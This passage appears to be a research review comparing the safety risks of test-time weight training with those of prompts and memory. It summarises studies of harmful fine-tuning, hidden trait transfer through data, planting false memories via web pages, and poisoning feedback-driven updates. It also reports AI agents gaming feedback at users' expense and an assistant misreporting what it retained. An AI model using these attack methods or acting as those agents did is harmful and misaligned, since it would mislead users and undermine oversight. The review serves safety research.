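Refusals can survive some random changes to a model's weights. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open models in random directions and measured how often each model complied with 80 harmful requests. Each model stayed as safe as before within a certain distance of its original weights, a region they call the safety basin, and abruptly lost its refusals beyond it. The basin was wider in larger models. They concluded that fine-tuning breaks refusals by moving a model out of its basin, and that it's safe as long as the model stays inside.

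The basin was mapped by moving the weights in random directions, so its width isn't a safe distance for every update. The formal definition in *AsFT* (2025) also covers only random directions, up to a fixed size. A gradient step on harmful text can move the weights out of the basin over a much shorter distance.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared weight changes of the same length in different directions. On Qwen2.5 7B, they found with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the safety score unchanged at one modest scale. A short move in the worst direction they found destroyed every ability they measured. They also rescaled the weight changes from three kinds of fine-tuning to the same length as the random ones. The direction from fine-tuning on data like the model's original training data behaved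 much like a random one. In the direction from ordinary instruction data, scores fell after a shorter move. In the direction from ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful data, safety collapsed rapidly.

The harmful fine-tuning test is the clearest evidence here that an update's length alone doesn't explain the damage. Refusals collapsed, while scores for maths, coding and general knowledge held up. This conflicts with part of the paper's own summary, which says harmful fine-tuning moves the weights in nearly the worst direction and so degrades the model's capabilities. The direction was close to the worst only for safety, so a provider that checked only the usual capability scores would have missed the damage.

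Chen and colleagues also found that the basin has a flat floor when finished answers are scored as right or wrong, but that measures based on probabilities change smoothly. This fits the earlier example, in which the odds of compliance rose a lot before the model's answer changed.

### When smaller updates do help

The size of the update still matters, because it has to move the model far enough in a harmful direction to change its behaviour. The best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad examples in one narrow area also behaves badly on other topics. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein trained adapters for GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on insecure code. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, using 240 unfinished sentences about topics such as power, harm and deception.

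Only two of the open models became misaligned in both of their training runs. In all seven open-model runs that produced misalignment, the model learned most of the task before becoming misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding task after eight of 40 steps, when its answers were not yet measurably worse than those of the copy trained on secure code. Stopping early avoided misalignment in all seven runs, keeping at least 90% of the task in five of them and 75% and 87% in the other two. GPT-4o's intermediate versions weren't available, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This kept 97.7% of the model's performance on the task and removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

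These results are encouraging for a provider that can choose its own settings, but they don't give a safe number of steps. Each step used 128 examples, so eight steps covered about a thousand. "Safe" here means only that Schreiber and Goldstein found no statistically significant difference, so a small one is still possible.

Early stopping failed on a different kind of data, reckless medical advice. All 12 models trained on it became misaligned, on average after 38.6% of the training, and no stopping point avoided this while keeping 90% of the task performance. The paper's explanation is that bad medical advice is close in meaning to the questions about harm, so a model can hardly learn one without the other. In terms of the formula, the gradients for the task and the harm point in similar directions, so a shorter update reduces the benefit and the harm together.

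Schreiber and Goldstein also cite Afonin and colleagues' finding that examples in a prompt cause misalignment at rates of 2% to 17% for medical and security topics, but never for insecure code. Training on insecure code may therefore have an effect that including it in a prompt doesn't, though the studies used different models, and the training used far more text than fits in a prompt.

These results don't apply directly to refusals. The GPT-4o copy trained on insecure code at the default learning rate still refused 98.1% of harmful requests in a standard test, compared with 99.0% for the copy trained on secure code. So a model can become broadly misaligned and still refuse nearly all harmful requests. Small models can also lose their refusals in a few steps, as the previous section showed, whereas among open models, insecure code consistently misaligned only those with more than 200 billion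 weights. Tests of TTT on 8-billion-weight models could easily miss broad misalignment.

### Same settings, opposite results

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, kept the learning rate fixed and changed the data. They used Zuo and colleagues' method, in which a model answers each question many times and learns from the majority answer. Training five small models for 250 steps on maths problems alone changed the attack success rate by six percentage points or less in 14 of 15 tests, and lowered it from 35% to 5% in the other.

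The team then mixed harmful requests into the maths problems and tested the models on similar requests they hadn't seen. The model became safer in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and request collection, didn't change in one and became more harmful in one. The table shows the results for the most effective collection, which earlier researchers had optimised against Llama 3 8B. It also gives accuracy on the maths problems after training with and without the harmful requests. All figures are percentages.

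| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Maths, trained without harmful requests | Maths, trained with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74 | 0 | 14.8 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82 | 94 | 37.7 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18 | 0 | 10.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8 | 0 | 31.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90 | 88 | 14.0 | 0.0 |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that this training amplifies whatever a model already does, so safe models become safer and vulnerable ones more harmful. There is good evidence that safe models become safer, but only one model supports the claim about vulnerable ones. Of the three models that started above 70%, one rose by 12 points, one hardly changed and one stopped complying altogether. The 12-point rise isn't much larger than the noise, since the same model had a different starting rate on this collection, 76%, in another of their tests.

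They explain that refusals usually win the vote because the method treats the last token of each response as its answer, and refusals tend to end alike while harmful answers end in many different ways. If a model complied in 47 of 64 responses, with varied endings, and refused in the other 17, all with the same ending, the refusals would win the vote and the update would make refusing more likely.

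Some of the extra safety may simply reflect damage to the model. Adding harmful requests lowered maths accuracy in all 15 combinations, by 1.5 to 14 points, even though the team trained for longer to compensate for the diluted data. Llama 3 8B ended at 0%, below the 6.5% it had scored before any training. The team found that some models answered many different problems with stock phrases, and a model that does this will also give fewer useful answers to harmful requests.

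Other data had the opposite effect on the same models. Adding 50 ordinary instructions to the maths problems raised the attack success rate in all five models, by 2 to 16 points. Prompts that combined a harmful request with a maths question raised Llama 3 8B's rate on a different collection from about 1% to 45%. A version of these prompts built from other requests had only a temporary effect.

The updates in these tests may have differed in size, so the study isolates the effect of direction less cleanly than Chen and colleagues' comparison. It also didn't test models that only read the added text, so it can't show that TTT is worse than a prompt. But it does show that a provider can't judge an update's safety from the learning rate and the number of steps.

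### What safety training has covered

Prompts can also push a model towards compliance, but the coverage argument gives a reason to expect weight updates to be worse. Safety training exposes a model to a huge variety of contexts and corrects it when it responds badly. This gradually improves one set of weights, but it doesn't test how the model would behave if someone changed those weights afterwards. Even a strange prompt is therefore the kind of input that safety training prepared the model for, while a weight update changes the trained model itself.

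Some evidence supports this. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which ordinary safety training leaves out. When an attacker supplied the first five tokens of a harmful reply, the attack's success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke the model's safety, though in several cases less badly than before. Training on more contexts therefore helped much more against attacks through the context than against attacks through the weights. Work by Chen and colleagues hints that a model can also be prepared for weight changes, since making it robust to random noise in its weights reduced how much it forgot in later fine-tuning.

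The safety basin is evidence against a simple version of the argument. Models keep refusing after random weight changes that no developer trained them to withstand, so unfamiliar weights alone aren't enough to break refusals. Peng and colleagues even found that slight random changes made known jailbreak prompts much less effective. A defender could reply that training only needs to cover the harmful directions, but then the direction of the update explains much of the damage.

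Chen and colleagues raise a different objection, that weight changes and input changes may not be separate dangers. Their argument is the rank-one patch argument in reverse. If a layer can produce any output, then for a given input, some change to that input has exactly the same effect as a change to the layer's weights, so a model that breaks under one should break under the other. They make this argument for the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. But an attacker can only enter real tokens, and the required change may not correspond to any text. The equivalence also holds for only one input at a time, as with the patch.

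Many-shot jailbreaking also shows that safety training can miss some contexts. Training on short attacks left long ones effective, and training on longer ones helped. If the risk depends on what safety training covers, changing weights isn't inherently more dangerous than changing prompts, and developers could narrow the gap in risk by including weight updates in safety training.

Developers could test the coverage argument by training one copy of a model to keep refusing after simulated test-time updates, and using the same amount of computation to train another copy on extra contexts. The argument predicts that the first copy would refuse much more reliably after new updates of the same kind.

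Another test would compare prompts and weight updates that change a model's answers to harmless questions by the same amount. If both weakened refusals equally, the size of the change in behaviour would explain the damage, and coverage would not be needed as an explanation.

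## Can harmless-looking data act through the weights but not through the prompt?

Another argument that TTT is riskier than ICL is that some text could be dangerous to train on without looking dangerous, if the direction of an update matters as much as its size. A person or a filter can judge a prompt by its content, but a gradient step also responds to statistical patterns that no reader would notice. A user could then upload harmless-looking training data and get a model with altered behaviour.

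The main evidence that harmless-looking data can act through the weights but not through the prompt is subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from training data unrelated to that trait.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. In their best-known experiment, they used a system prompt to instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same model, on the remaining numbers. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Broad misalignment passed from teacher to student the same way, even after the team removed numbers with negative associations.

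Gisler and colleagues found that ordinary sentences can carry a preference too. They told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. They kept only paraphrases that another model rated as almost perfectly faithful. A student trained on 10,000 paraphrases from a dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 points more often than a student of a neutral teacher. The gain was 11.1 points for eagles and under 4 for the other three animals, and the gain for owls wasn't statistically significant.

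The effect was about as strong when the sentences insulted the animal. Students trained on faithful paraphrases of sentences insulting dolphins named dolphins 18.1 points more often, though a reader judging the data by its content would expect the opposite. A second model and some manual inspection found that fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases had softened the insults, but no human checked them systematically.

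More worrying traits can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment and trained students on 100,000 of its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of control teachers. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. Its students, trained only on numbers, answered in French 23.5% of the time when the name was female and never when it was male.

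In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, which carry much more information than the text alone. TTT on supplied examples normally has only the text. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on the text alone, it didn't answer in French until it had seen about 3.4 million examples.

### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

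Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single small gradient step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) restates its core. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and training then moves the teacher's weights a short distance δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs change by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The student takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs on that input. With a squared-error loss, the step is

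Δθ = η Jᵀ(Jδ)

Its dot product with the teacher's movement is

δ · Δθ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

So the student's step can't point away from the teacher's movement, whatever the input. If the teacher took a gradient step on some loss, such as the loss on the answer "owl", a small enough student step won't raise that loss.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both zero. Its "number" output is a + b and its "owl" output is b. Training the teacher to favor owls raises b to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student is trained only on the teacher's number output. With η = 0.5, one step raises both of the student's weights to 0.5. Its number output now matches the teacher's, and its owl output has risen from 0 to 0.5, although its training data contained nothing about owls.

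If the student had started with a at 2 instead of 0, its number output would have been too high, so the same kind of step would have lowered both weights by 0.5. Its owl output would then have fallen to −0.5. This is why the theorem requires a shared starting point.

The experiments mostly agree. When Dubiński and colleagues trained students on a Qwen teacher's answers, a Qwen student partly acquired the teacher's skill at counting letters, but a model from the Nemotron family acquired none of it. But there are exceptions. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a method that selects existing preference pairs that happen to favour a trait. Training on 25,000 of these pairs made five different models more sycophantic or more misaligned.

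The need for a shared starting point doesn't protect a TTT service, because an attacker can often use the service's own model as the teacher. Gisler and colleagues did this with a commercial model, simply by giving it a system prompt.

The theorem's other conditions are harder to meet. It covers one step, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that later steps start from different weights, where the guarantee no longer applies. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have moved, but a teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt has the same weights as the student. And the theorem gives only the direction of the student's movement, not its size, so the movement could be too small to change any answer.

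### Does the same data work in a prompt?

The argument about TTT also requires that the data have no such effect in a prompt. Hu and colleagues cite Cloud and colleagues as showing that language models can't infer the teacher's favourite animal by inspecting the data. Hu and colleagues got a consistent result when they had GPT-5.4-mini look at examples of the numbers and propose system prompts that might have produced them, with feedback on how well each proposal fitted. None of the 20 resulting prompts named the animal.

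But a bias can influence a model that fails to identify it. GPT-5.4-mini also differs from the Qwen teacher that wrote the numbers, so it may have lacked whatever a Qwen student uses to decode them. A direct comparison would put the numbers in the prompt of one copy of a model, train another copy on them, and ask both for their favourite animal. GPT-5.4-mini's failure to infer the bias makes it plausible that only the trained copy would change, but doesn't establish it.

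Dubiński and colleagues compared prompting with training on hidden data in a different task, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network. With up to 128 solved examples in its prompt, the model did worse than always guessing the average. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities over 260,000 unrelated texts explained 38% of the variation in the outputs. Training on unrelated data therefore taught the model something that open examples in a prompt didn't, but the comparison is uneven because the prompt contained far fewer examples and none of the hidden data.

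Prompts can also have influence that no reader would notice. In *Model Hypnosis* (2026), Boix-Adsera and Tessler put an irrelevant story before a question and measured how the wording of each sentence affected the answer. Over thousands of random combinations, the effects roughly added up:

log-odds of "yes" ≈ β + β₁(s₁) + β₂(s₂) + …

Here sᵢ is the wording chosen for sentence i, and βᵢ(sᵢ) is its estimated effect. They then combined wordings that pushed the answer in the same direction. In one case, rewording a six-sentence story about a walk raised from 6% to 99.93% the probability that Qwen3 8B would say it's right to harm one person to prevent five greater harms. The log-odds rose by about 10, or 1.7 per sentence.

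Harmless-looking prompts also influenced commercial reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 5 said it was conscious either every time or never, depending on which ten animals were listed before the question. Typos in a story moved GPT-5.6 Terra's agreement with the same moral claim from 31% to 87%. Prompts designed for one model often pushed other models in the same direction.

These results refute the claim that a reader can always judge a prompt by its content, but they don't show that prompts and weight updates are equally open to hidden influence. Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested choices between two answers, and for the commercial models they picked questions on which the model didn't already strongly favor one answer. They didn't test whether irrelevant wording can make a model comply with a harmful request, where safety training makes one answer much more likely from the start. The attacker also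 needs thousands of trial queries to find the right wording, whereas a biased teacher produces suitable training data just by answering unrelated questions.

### Is subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on the kind of adapter used for training. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 number sequences per animal and varied the adapter's rank. The table shows how often the student named the target animal, in percent.

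| Adapter rank | Cat | Wolf | Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5 | 8.9 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10.7 | 1.0 | 16.6 |
| 8 | 39.0 | 20.8 | 22.8 |
| 32 | 12.3 | 50.4 | 21.1 |
| 128 | 1.4 | 37.1 | 71.9 |
| 512 | 1.8 | 10.3 | 6.5 |

For each animal, the preference was strongest at an intermediate adapter rank, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. It usually weakened or vanished when the student's system prompt differed from the one used in training. Most of the effect came from what the adapter did at one word in the system prompt, the model's name. Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no effect at any rank.

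Independent work supports the central finding. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also found that full fine-tuning failed to transfer preferences in three open-weight models. They explain the usual effect with a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's activations. The teacher's system prompt acts much like such a vector, and low-rank training on the teacher's outputs teaches the student a similar one. But they couldn't get the effect with plain gradient descent, even with the settings that had worked for Nief and colleagues.

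Hu and colleagues' experiments show that the effect is not just a LoRA artefact. They trained a "soft prompt", a set of vectors that needn't correspond to any words, to make the teacher's numbers more likely, and then asked the model to put this prompt into words. In 18 of 20 runs on Qwen data, the model's text named the animal. The method also recovered the animal from data that had barely changed the Llama students trained on it, so the trait was in the data but those students had failed to learn it. When Hu and colleagues trained only the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, without LoRA, the Llama students acquired the preference too.

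The success with paraphrases doesn't contradict the LoRA account, because Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method isn't public. Their result seems to conflict with *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which says that paraphrasing destroys the signal, but the effect depends on what is paraphrased and by whom. Gisler and colleagues say that the researchers who earlier reported weaker transfer had reworded the task prompts. In the Gisler experiment, the biased teacher wrote the paraphrases, so its choice of words could carry the preference.

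Even if subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, TTT could easily reproduce it, because many TTT systems train LoRA adapters. The bracket task in the first section used rank 64, well within the range where preferences transferred. A service would probably also keep the same system prompt for training and answering, and the effect is strongest when the two match.

### Thousands of examples or a handful

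The amount of training is a stronger reason to doubt that subliminal learning threatens ordinary TTT. The table compares experiments that trained on text alone with the two main studies of attacks on TTT. The step counts for the first three rows are estimates from the number of examples, passes and batch size.

| Experiment | Examples | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| Letter counting (Dubiński and colleagues) | 11,000 | 130 |
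| Animals through numbers (Nief and colleagues) | 10,000 | 450 |
| Animals through paraphrases (Gisler and colleagues) | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| TTT on demonstrations (Antonelli and colleagues) | 5 | 1–10 |
| TTT during a conversation (Feng and colleagues) | 11 | 11 |

In the letter-counting experiment, training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised the student's accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. This run was the shortest of the three, but it still used about a thousand times as many examples as the conversation attack. No one appears to have shown hidden transfer in a language model with as few examples and steps as TTT uses per query. Blank and colleagues note that the original work found an effect after a single step, but in small networks rather than language models.

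The amount of biased data also matters at larger scales. When Hu and colleagues replaced part of a 10,000-example dataset with unbiased numbers, the student's preference weakened.

Thousands of examples may not be necessary. In Hu and colleagues' data, the average loss was 0.410 under the teacher's real system prompt and 0.516 under the default one. If these are averages per token, as is usual, a sequence of 40 tokens is typically about 70 times as likely under the real prompt. Someone who knew both prompts could tell from a few sequences which one the teacher had. So a small dataset may contain enough information to reveal a trait, and a more efficient training method might extract it.

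Some forms of TTT already use more data. The discovery method in the first section trains on 25,600 attempts at one problem. But the model writes those attempts itself, so an outsider has less opportunity to insert text from a biased teacher. Such text could more plausibly enter through shared updates. A service that retrains a model on customers' conversations could collect thousands of examples, many written by the same model under customers' own system prompts. It is unknown whether hidden preferences would survive in such mixed data.

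### Ordinary examples that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can also weaken refusals when the data carries no hidden trait, and this takes far fewer examples than passing on a trait does. Xie and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 with a small set of benign examples. Fifty ordinary instructions were enough in the experiments by Wei and colleagues and by Khattar and colleagues described in the previous section.

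Fifty examples is much closer to the scale of TTT than 10,000. But not all harmless text weakens refusals. Feng and colleagues found that updating on harmless user messages left refusals about as strong as before, perhaps because those messages came without helpful replies to learn from.

It isn't clear whether the same benign examples would weaken refusals in a prompt, but the Bayesian account of many-shot jailbreaking suggests that the effect would be small. A model that refuses harmful requests and one that complies with them would answer harmless questions in much the same way, so the examples give little evidence about which of the two to imitate. Training on them can still weaken refusals, because a gradient step that makes helpful openings more likely after harmless questions can also make them more likely after harmful ones. If a direct test confirmed this difference, benign examples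 would show more clearly than subliminal learning does that data can be safe in a prompt but dangerous to train on.

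## What remains after the query, and can it be removed?

Harmful training data matters less if its effects disappear after one answer. The risk therefore depends on persistence (how long an influence lasts) and reversibility (whether anyone can remove it). The two don't always go together. A false line in an assistant's notes might affect its answers for years, although a user who finds it can delete it in seconds. An adapter might exist for only a minute, but nobody can take back an email the model sends during that time.

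The two main attack studies both reset the model's weights, one after each query and the other after each conversation, while many assistants now keep text from one conversation to the next. A defender of TTT can therefore argue that how long information lasts depends on the operator's choices, not on whether it is stored in weights.

### The same resets for weights and text

A fair test of this claim compares weights and text under the same reset policy.

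| When the operator resets | Weights | Text | Whose later answers can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each query | Episodic TTT | A single prompt | Nobody's |
| After each conversation | Session-persistent TTT | The conversation history | The same user's, until the conversation ends |
| Only on request, for one user | A personal adapter | An assistant's long-term memory | The same user's |
| Only on request, for everyone | A shared update | A shared memory | Every user's |

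Comparing across rows is misleading because the apparent difference in risk may come entirely from the reset policy. This can make a shared update look dangerous next to a single prompt, or episodic TTT look harmless compared with a long-term memory.

An operator that adapts weights during a conversation has to reset the text as well as the weights. Feng and colleagues found with Qwen3 8B that replies written with the adapted weights can still make the original model more likely to comply.

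### Text that outlasts the conversation

An assistant with long-term memory stores facts about its user and adds some of them to later prompts. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outsider could plant a false memory. The attacker controls only something the assistant reads, such as a web page or a shared document, and cannot access the memory directly. The attack succeeds only if the assistant stores the false memory, retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it.

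When assistants managed their own memories, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories meant to change how it talks to the user. Once a model had retrieved a false memory about how to carry out tasks, it acted on it in related tasks 60% to 89% of the time, depending on the model.

These figures overstate the overall risk because each covers only one stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the false memories about tasks. Retrieval worked 94% of the time, and the model acted on 60% of the memories retrieved, so the combined rate was less than 4%. Across the six models, Pulipaka and colleagues report combined success rates of 3.0% to 66.0% for actions and 41.0% to 73.9% for conversation. The combined rate never exceeded 5% when the later request was unrelated to the false memory.

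The team also tried some of the attacks by hand on commercial websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. The team chose attacks that had already succeeded, so the result confirms that real products have the weakness but doesn't measure how often an attack would work. An earlier paper, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), describes similar lasting influence through the saved information in Google's Gemini assistant.

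The kind of stored text matters too. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compares text planted in the current conversation, in long-term memory, and in reusable skills, which an agent saves for later tasks. Skills were the most vulnerable overall. Agents that mostly resisted attacks within a single interaction were still vulnerable when the planted text took effect in a later one. A safety test that clears everything between requests could therefore miss these delayed attacks.

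In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), attacks on two agents succeeded 50.46% of the time on average, and more often when an agent read and wrote memory more aggressively. An operator could reduce this risk by making the agent store less, or by checking where an entry came from before using it. So far, the defender's claim holds up well, because both text and weight updates persist only if the operator keeps them.

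### Memory and weights in self-evolving agents

Persistent changes can also do harm without an attacker. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that improve themselves from experience, some by training their weights and others by adding to a memory.

One of the memory agents, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through three rounds of software tasks and wrote down strategies while its weights stayed fixed. With those strategies in its context, its refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The other 25% of its replies were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

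In another test, Shao and colleagues gave seven models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with the feedback each action received. In more than 60% of cases, several leading models then chose actions that had earned good feedback over ones that served the user or the business. When a user had been shot, one medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Without the records, none of the models did anything unsafe.

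Training models' weights on tasks they generated themselves also lowered every model's score on safety tests, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A computer-use agent that had refused harmful instructions carried them out after training.

Shao and colleagues suggest that weight changes erode safety gradually, whereas memory can cause a sudden collapse. In a simulated customer service job of 100 rounds, the memory agent's behaviour was stable until about round 60. Shortly before the collapse, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. The difference is plausible because one striking record can change how a model interprets its whole context, while a small gradient step changes the weights only slightly. But the evidence for sudden collapse is weak, since it comes from one model in one scenario, with ten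 test queries at each check.

These experiments also don't show whether memory or training is more dangerous. The coding agent with a memory had 480 billion weights, while the self-trained models had between 7 and 70 billion, and most of the safety tests were different. A matched test would give two copies of one model the same experience and let one keep notes while the other trained.

Neither kind of damage was easy to repair while keeping what the agent had learned. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe replies from 59.5% to 62.75%.

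Deleting everything the agent has learned works much better. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a later benchmark for agents with memory, found that removing the accumulated memory substantially reduced the attack success rate. Similarly, an operator that kept a copy of the original weights can restore them. For both memory and weights, the hard problem is removing the harmful part while keeping the rest.

### When one user's input affects another

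The consequences are more serious when users share the state that changes. Researchers first studied this in image classifiers that adapt to a batch of images at test time. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that malicious images in a batch can change how the model classifies someone else's unaltered image.

The attack mostly works through batch normalisation, which subtracts the batch's average from each value inside the network and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. Suppose two ordinary images have the values 1 and 3. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the second image's value becomes 1. If an attacker adds an image with the value 8, the average rises to 4 and the standard deviation to about 2.9, so the second image's value becomes −0.34.

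When malicious images made up 5% of a batch, the attack made the model misclassify a chosen image as the attacker intended more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C, a standard collection of corrupted photographs. The attacker was unusually powerful, though, because it knew the model's weights and could see the other images in the batch. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) studies a similar threat to an online model that both an attacker and ordinary users query, and measures the errors on the ordinary users' images.

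Today's language models normalise each token separately, so the batch normalisation attack doesn't apply to them directly. A gradient step computed on several users' data could still have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues note that adapting to one image at a time avoids the problem, and episodic TTT avoids it for language models.

The nearest evidence on language models comes from training on user feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies services that periodically update a model on upvotes and downvotes. An ordinary user can attack such a service by getting the model to state a falsehood some of the time and upvoting it when it does. After the next update, the model can repeat the falsehood to everyone. The team reports that a few hundred such interactions were enough, and that the attack could also plant false financial news and insecure coding habits, while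 the model's general ability hardly changed.

To find an upper limit, Hillel and colleagues put 200 false examples directly into a training set of 2,000. The model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open ones. An ordinary user couldn't insert such examples, so these rates don't apply to the voting attack. The models also had only about 7 billion weights. One person would rarely supply a tenth of a large service's feedback, but Hillel and colleagues cite research by Souly and colleagues suggesting that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If that holds for feedback too, a large user base would offer less protection than it seems to.

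More frequent updates would give attackers more chances. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes having models learn from users' follow-up messages. The paper warns that users could exploit continual updates to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, and that its method can't by itself distinguish malicious signals from honest ones.

Text can also carry influence between users if the operator shares it. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) presents an agent memory that shares useful experience across users while keeping each person's preferences separate. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that corrupt entries can spread through a shared memory faster than checks on each agent can contain them. Influence can spread even through a single shared prompt. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), one model call controlled two robots, and text injected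 into one robot's observations affected the other in three of five runs in one experiment and all five in another. Giving each robot a separate call stopped the spread.

Isolation therefore works for both methods if the operator sets it up in advance. Afterwards, text is easier to separate by user than weights are. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Mudgal and colleagues in which a pooled memory returned one user's entries to another. Checking who owned each entry was enough to block this. Weights trained on everyone's data have no ownership labels, so an operator can't sort them by user.

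### Removing one update

The easiest way to reverse a weight change is to remove all of it. If the change is in an adapter, the operator can detach the adapter and leave the original model intact, as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) notes of its own adapter. If the operator has merged the adapter into the base weights, as Baseten does with its hourly updates, the operator needs a saved copy (a snapshot) of the weights from before the change. Both methods restore the earlier weights exactly, but they discard everything useful the model has learned since.

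Removing one item is harder, because later updates depend on earlier ones. Take a model with a single weight, w, that learns a number x with the loss ½(w − x)². The gradient is w − x, so with a step size of 0.5, each step moves w halfway to x:

w ← w − 0.5(w − x)

Suppose a weight w starts at 0 and each update moves it halfway to the value being learned. Learning 4 moves w to 2, and learning 2 then leaves it unchanged. If the operator is later asked to remove the 4, w should become 1, its value had the model only ever learned 2. Subtracting the recorded first update, +2, gives 0 instead, because the second update was zero only as a result of the first. Without the 4, it would have been +1.

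Subtracting the recorded update becomes less accurate as more updates follow. In this example, each later step halves what remains of the first update, so after ten more steps only 0.002 of the original 2 is left. Subtracting 2 at that point would cause a far larger error than leaving the remainder in place. For this simple loss, the operator could calculate the remainder and subtract that instead. In a neural network, each update also changes later gradients in complicated ways, so there is no simple formula for the remainder.

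*Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020) proposed removing data by subtracting recorded updates, and acknowledged that the result differs from a model that never saw the data. According to *Revisiting the Past* (2025), nobody appears to have implemented this method for large language models. A developer would also have to record the updates during training, since it can't recover them later.

The exact solution is to restore the snapshot from just before the unwanted item and repeat the later updates. In the example, that means going back to w = 0 and learning 2, which gives 1. If thousands of users have updated the model since then, a single deletion could require repeating all of their updates.

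Removing a message's influence should take much less computation with session-persistent TTT. In Feng and colleagues' design, the updates depend only on the user's messages, so a service could rebuild the adapter without generating any replies again. Their adapter has only rank 16, so saving a copy after each message seems practical. The service would also have to save the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, because a deleted message could otherwise still influence later updates through them. It would also have to repeat any random choices made in training. No one has reported testing this on a TTT service.

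An operator without snapshots can try machine unlearning, which trains a model further to suppress what it learned from particular data. This is less reliable than restoring weights saved before the model was trained on that data. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data can quickly bring back the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

### Removing one message

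Deleting text seems much simpler than undoing a weight update. If an operator removes a line from a prompt and runs the model again, the result is exactly what the model would have produced without the line, apart from any randomness in choosing tokens. But a conversation also contains replies that the model wrote after reading the line, and those may still reflect it.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a model that they live in Paris and later asks it other questions. Deleting every message that matches "I live in Paris" isn't enough, because the later answers still reveal the location. Ohrimenko found similar failures in ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. Copilot, for instance, removed a fact from its saved memories and said it wouldn't retain it, but then referred to the fact because it was still in the chat history.

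Ohrimenko calls a reply "tainted" by a message if the message was in the model's context when it wrote the reply. The taint also passes through chains of replies. If a model sees only the last five messages, the first message soon drops out of its context, but a reply written before then may repeat the information, and a later reply may pick it up from that one. To delete the first message properly, the operator has to delete or regenerate every reply in the chain.

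This is the same problem as in the example with one weight. The second update depended on the first, just as a later reply depends on an earlier message. In both cases, removing the earlier item without redoing what followed leaves the wrong result.

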